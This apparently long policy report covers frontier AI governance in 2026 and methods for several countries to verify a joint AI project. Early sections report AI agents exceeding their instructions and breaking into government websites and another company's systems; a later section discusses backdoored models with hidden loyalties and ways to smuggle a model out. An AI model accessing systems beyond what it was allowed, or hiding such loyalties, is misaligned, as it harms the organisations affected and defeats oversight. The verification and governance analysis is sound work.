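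The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models for the second time that summer. It had just disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including cases where agents got into government websites without permission.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of a developer shelving a nearly finished model because of how it behaved. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision left it without a new top model for roughly a month. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

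All the public evidence suggests that management made these decisions on its own researchers' advice, though the committee may have played a part in private. Management also had its own reasons to be careful. California was investigating the company, a flotation was coming, and Brockman was due at the White House the next day to sign the safety accord. A second public disaster would have been very expensive, so caution may also have been in the company's financial interest.

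### Safety rules that change under pressure

A developer's safety framework is supposed to settle such questions before money is at stake. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. But the April 2025 version didn't specify those safeguards. OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level.

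OpenAI hadn't written detailed safeguards when Astra arrived. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI therefore had to improvise its protections when it needed them. The complaint is fair, though it is hard to write detailed safeguards for abilities that nobody has yet seen. A better framework would have required work to stop until the safeguards existed. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would update its framework, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for slowing down.

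OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. The framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development at the Critical level, applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, and says only that the company "may" seek outside advice. The difference matters because California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the state's law.

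OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* announcement replies that the older document remains the foundation of its safety work and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI may intend to keep its stronger promises while ensuring that a state can enforce only the weaker ones. It has since moved towards stricter rules, at least in principle. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

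Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and still allows for a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped. Anthropic had also found that a single company might be unable to meet Anthropic's highest security standards without a government's help. In place of the pledge, it promised regular public reports on risk. METR's criticism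 of the first report suggests that the reports have some value.

The argument about racing is serious, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of it: a team that takes precautions alone may lose to one that doesn't. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. The pledge was useful because it would bind the company when a pause required a major sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. If the company now leads the race, as Karpf thinks, its new condition for a delay may already be met.

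The decision also tests the Trust. Anthropic's policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trustees, so the trustees presumably knew about this one in advance. There is no public sign that they objected. They may have found the reasons convincing, which would be legitimate, but the Trust exists to protect the mission when commercial pressure is strong, and it could at least have explained its view.

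On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they agree much more on the charge of inconsistency than on what Anthropic should do.

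### Company scorecards

Individual cases can mislead, so systematic comparisons of the companies are also useful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire that some companies answered.

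| Developer | Overall grade | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | The Trust and the founders |
| OpenAI | C+ | A nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | C | Alphabet, an ordinary listed company |
| xAI | D | Its founder |
| Z.ai, a Chinese developer | D | An ordinary company |
| Meta | D | Its founder |
| DeepSeek | D | Its founder |
| Alibaba | D- | A partnership of managers |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The two mission-led companies scored highest, but Google DeepMind, which its parent owns outright, scored much closer to them than to Meta. The grades predate the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's change of policy. Companies earned credit for having good written policies, but the events of 2026 depended on whether anyone followed or rewrote those policies.

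In another comparison, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the commitment to protect models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

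A zero doesn't prove a company had bad security, because companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The study does show that the public couldn't check most of that promise. There is also reason to be cautious about scorecards in general, since the company with the highest score later took a week to discover that its own agents had hacked another company.

### Does the structure make a difference?

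Lévesque compares Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's earlier structures, and draws the bolder conclusion that legal form makes little difference to what a company does. Lévesque writes that "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market".

Much of the record fits this view. Investors helped to reverse OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, and the terms of later funding pushed the company to restructure. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition, even though its board and trust were designed to resist such pressure. The failures of 2026 also look alike across governance structures, since Anthropic's and Meta's models got into other organisations' systems during tests too.

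But three companies are a small sample, and they differ in more than their legal form. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, so its good grades might come from their beliefs and not from the Trust. Following one company over time doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI changed its structure while its models were becoming valuable and its rivals were getting stronger, and either of those developments could explain why it behaved more commercially.

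Secrecy makes the sample even smaller. The public knows about the committee's two formal requests only because Musk sued OpenAI and his case reached trial. Without that lawsuit, it would look as if the committee had never delayed anything. The Trust has never faced a similar trial, so its apparent inactivity is weak evidence that it has done nothing. Secrecy can also hide failures. OpenAI might never have disclosed the warnings it missed in May and June if Hugging Face hadn't announced the attack.

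It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without their overseers. A committee with a veto may rarely need to use it, because managers don't propose releases they expect it to reject. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example, or management might have made the same choice without a committee.

An ordinary company can also hold back a model without a trust or nonprofit requiring it to, as Google did. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. ChatGPT's sensational success prompted Google to announce a public chatbot based on LaMDA about two months later, in February 2023.

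Lévesque's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that developers always put money before safety, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up some revenue for safety. A narrower claim is better supported, that no overseer outside management is publicly known to have blocked a frontier model against management's determined opposition. The OpenAI delays whose length is known lasted weeks. This could be because overseers are weak or because they have rarely needed to insist.

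OpenAI's first annual report could help settle whether overseers have stopped or delayed the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee required safeguards or delays, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The most informative disclosures would be any requests that management resisted, because only those test the committee's power.

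## How several parties could verify a joint project

Musk's lawsuit revealed some of the OpenAI committee's work, but the members of a joint project might not have a court they all trust. They would need multi-party verification, in which several parties with different interests run the checks themselves, so that none has to rely on another's word.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became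 necessary. Signing therefore didn't commit anyone to slowing down.

### What the members would check

If America, China and several other countries trained a model together in data centres on their own territory, each would want to know how much computing power the others were using, what they were training and whether they were following the agreed rules. Each would also worry about who could run or copy the finished model, and whether it secretly favoured one of them.

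Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party that has to show its compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In a joint project every member would be both. The verifier has to confirm four things:

1. The prover did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
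4. The prover has no undeclared data centres.

A cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to fake, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. But any tool that shows an inspector the model might also let the inspector steal it.

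### Finding and counting the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan that much later work builds on. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in its memory. The chip's owner would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

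A register of new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. Production depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three firms that make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could visit random samples of chips to confirm that they are where the register lists them.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the company that owned them. They expect more work to identify most of the rest but still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

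Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is hiding the site, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

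How much this matters depends on the limit the members agree on. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. 10,000 hidden chips running at this rate would pass MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. They would take nearly eight years to pass the limit of 10²⁷ in Forethought's plan, though 100,000 chips could do it in under ten months. So satellites and a register could make the higher limit fairly hard to break, but they can't enforce the lower one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by America and China that would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small for a satellite to pick out.

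Nuclear inspections are a good precedent for site visits. The host's representatives accompany inspectors everywhere to protect secrets, and inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating. Baker and colleagues also note that America and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is much more to ask than a list of data centres.

### Sealing the records

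Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need a record of the chips' activity that the prover can't rewrite. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file or, in practice, find a second file with the same code.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and code it used since the last copy. It sends the verifier only a fingerprint of each record. If the verifier later asks to check a particular record, the developer can't substitute an altered one, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

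This doesn't stop a developer from leaving something out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a device that would sit on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would send the verifier fingerprints of all traffic in and out, while the prover stored the traffic itself.

The prover might suspect the device of leaking secrets. A simple optical splitter would give the prover an identical copy of the signal in the verifier's cable, so the prover could confirm that only fingerprints went out. The device would also overwrite parts of each message where someone could hide information, using random numbers that neither side can choose. To produce one, each side seals a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The two sides therefore don't have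 to agree on a chip that both trust, which would be very hard for America and China.

Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also warn that a prover could hide information in a model's ordinary answers and, in the worst case, smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips in under three days. The device monitors only the boundary, so guards would have to make sure there was no other way out.

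### Rerunning a random sample

The verifier can now test whether the sealed records are true. It picks a stretch of training at random and asks for the copy of the model saved at the start of that stretch, along with the data and code. A computer that the verifier trusts then repeats the training. If the result matches the next saved copy, the record passes.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but checking a small random sample is enough to catch fairly large lies. If a share f of the records is false, n independent random checks will all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

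| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction f of the records are false, a verifier needs to check roughly 3/f randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% are false, that means about 300 checks, whether there are ten thousand records or a million. The verifier must choose the sample after the prover has sealed the records, because a prover who knew the sample in advance could falsify only the records outside it.

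Reruns don't always match, even when everyone is honest, because chips round numbers as they add them and the result depends on the order of addition. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that makes results exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes work toward the same goal.

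Even if only one honest record in a thousand fails its check, 300 checks a month will produce at least one false alarm in 26% of months and 97% of years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete system, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But if the verifier ignores faults, a cheating party can blame its violations on malfunctions. The draft recommends agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a verdict of error or malice.

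The same draft argues that the checks don't have to be perfect. A state that wants to cheat will be deterred if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. This is reasonable for most violations, but less reassuring if a member believes that a few months of secret training could give it a permanent lead over everyone else.

Two organisations are testing parts of such a system. Amodo, an engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot reruns work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials are useful, but their conditions differ greatly from those in a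 data centre run by a hostile state.

### What the sample misses

The formula assumes that every false record is among those the verifier samples from and that a check always exposes it. If 1% of the records are false and each check catches a false record only half the time, the probability that 300 checks find one drops from 95% to 78%. If the prover can invent records consistent enough to pass every rerun, the probability is zero however many checks the verifier makes. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

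The records a verifier checks will not include training at an undeclared site, or secret work on declared chips that the prover leaves out. To detect secret work on declared chips, the verifier can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a prover has 100,000 chips in a data centre but declares work that should keep only 80,000 busy, either its software is inefficient or it is hiding something.

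Electricity use can help show whether a chip is training a model or serving customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this by measuring the current supplied to an H200 GPU, including when the GPU trains a model during periods declared as serving customers. This is a laboratory experiment, and measurements from a whole data centre would be much noisier.

Auditors could also check a company's own reports on how it uses its computing power. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on such reports, because a company that cheats will use whatever computing power nobody is monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log each job's chip time, user, model and data.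 In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could still hide the work of 6,000, enough to pass MAGIC's limit in about five days. The error matters much less for a rule about how a company divides its computing, since 26% isn't very different from 20%.

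People may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. None of these needs new technology, but they work badly if only a few loyal people know about a violation. A joint project has an advantage here if every site has staff from several countries.

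### Testing a model without copying it

Accurate records show how the members made a model, but the members also need to test what it can do. A secure room could let outsiders test the model without letting them take it away. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so that it can trust the results. The prover, whose model is being tested, controls the room and everything that leaves it. The model and the verifier's tests go in, and only an answer in an agreed form comes out. Afterwards, both sides watch as the computers' memory is wiped.

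If the secure room outputs only "pass" or "fail", it reveals a single bit of information, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. The drawback is that the verifier can't follow up on a surprising result. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer what went wrong, but only the checks that the parties agreed on can be run in a secure room.

Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem. They have built devices that measure a sealed container and show a green light if it holds a warhead, without revealing the warhead's design. No treaty has relied on these devices yet.

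Confidential computing does something similar inside a chip. The chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so neither side sees the other's secrets, and then signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the technology already works on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive.

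A frontier model is very sensitive, and the chips' defences have a poor record. According to an Intel count cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in a finished chip. A guarded room with no outside connection seems a better choice for rival states, though it would be slower and more expensive.

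### Keys that need several members

Members can encrypt the finished model and split the key, so that any k of n members can unlock it but fewer can't. The method dates from 1979 and uses simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and read off the 7. One member alone has a single point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. If the key should need three members, a parabola replaces the line, and so on. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing whatever.)

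Shared control of a key already works in practice. For example, the body that manages the internet's address system can use its master key only when at least three of seven keyholders take part.

Forethought's plan would require six of the nine founding members to combine their shares of the key to unlock the project. They could still do so if three shares were lost, and any four members could prevent unlocking by refusing. But six members who conspired could rebuild the key privately and keep it. Requiring more shares would make conspiracy harder but blocking easier, so the choice depends on which the members fear more.

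Splitting the key protects only a stored model. A computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy it. The members could guard the site together and restrict its connections. At a million bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months. A connection that slow might suit a small group of researchers, but a project with millions of customers would need far more capacity.

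Members could also require several signatures before a large training run starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype of this exists, and that nobody has settled what should happen when a member doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as a refusal, a few members can stall the project by doing nothing. If it counts as consent, someone could remove a member's veto by cutting its communications.

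### Looking for hidden loyalties

A model could pass every agreed test and still favour one member in situations the tests didn't cover. More tests help, but they can't rule this out. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in a model and hide it from any practical amount of outside testing.

Training records offer a better chance of finding a loyalty, because something in the training must have produced it. If the members have checked that the records are complete, they can search the data and code for anything that would teach the model to favour one side. Shavit suggests that such records might help a developer show that it hadn't inserted a back door. But the search would be enormous, and the material responsible might look ordinary.

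An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 gives some grounds for hope. Its researchers deliberately trained a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. So members should insist on full access for their own experts. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and the researchers hadn't tried as hard to hide it as a state might.

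The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to develop a tool that would inspect a model's internal workings to determine whether its answers look good for the right reasons. Such a tool could expose a hidden loyalty without anyone having to guess what triggers it. No current method can certify that a model is loyal to all its owners.

### What the members could use today

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap |
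|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and site visits | Where large data centres are | Work now above about 10,000 H100s | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip register | Who has the chips | Proposed; feasible now for new chips | Chips already sold |
| Fingerprints | That nobody changed a record later | Work now for files; only a design for a whole data centre | Work left out of the records |
| Rerunning samples | That declared work took place | Prototype | Forged records that pass |
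| Power sensors and computing accounts | Undeclared work on known chips | Experiments and proposals | Margin of error |
| Secure rooms | That a model passes agreed tests | Chip-based version works for less sensitive uses; guarded room proposed | Questions nobody agreed to ask |
| Split keys | That no member can unlock a stored model alone | Work now | Copying while the model runs |
| Joint approval of training runs | That enough members agreed | Proposed; no prototype | Members who don't reply |
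| Searches for hidden loyalties | That a model doesn't favour one member | Early research | No guarantee |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Work now | Small, loyal groups |

It is much easier to verify that training has stopped than that it is following agreed rules. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as the reliable last resort, since an inspector can confirm that a building has no power without understanding any code. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let operators switch them back on. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the most robust approach would be to stop making the chips (openparliament.ca).

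A joint project can't use that shortcut, because it has to keep its chips running. Its members could start with the methods that work now and put their most important data centres under joint guard. They would still have to accept a real risk of small hidden sites and hidden loyalties until the other methods improve.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI safety, where America and China could discuss how to verify a joint project. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that worries about access and verification will make the talks fragile. American, Chinese and other researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), they argue that better verification could allow the two countries to agree on more things.

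In 1963 America and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections for nuclear tests to allow on each other's soil. So, as War on the Rocks recounts, the test ban treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. A first agreement on AI could easily make the same compromise, covering the large data centres that satellites can see and leaving out the smaller ones.
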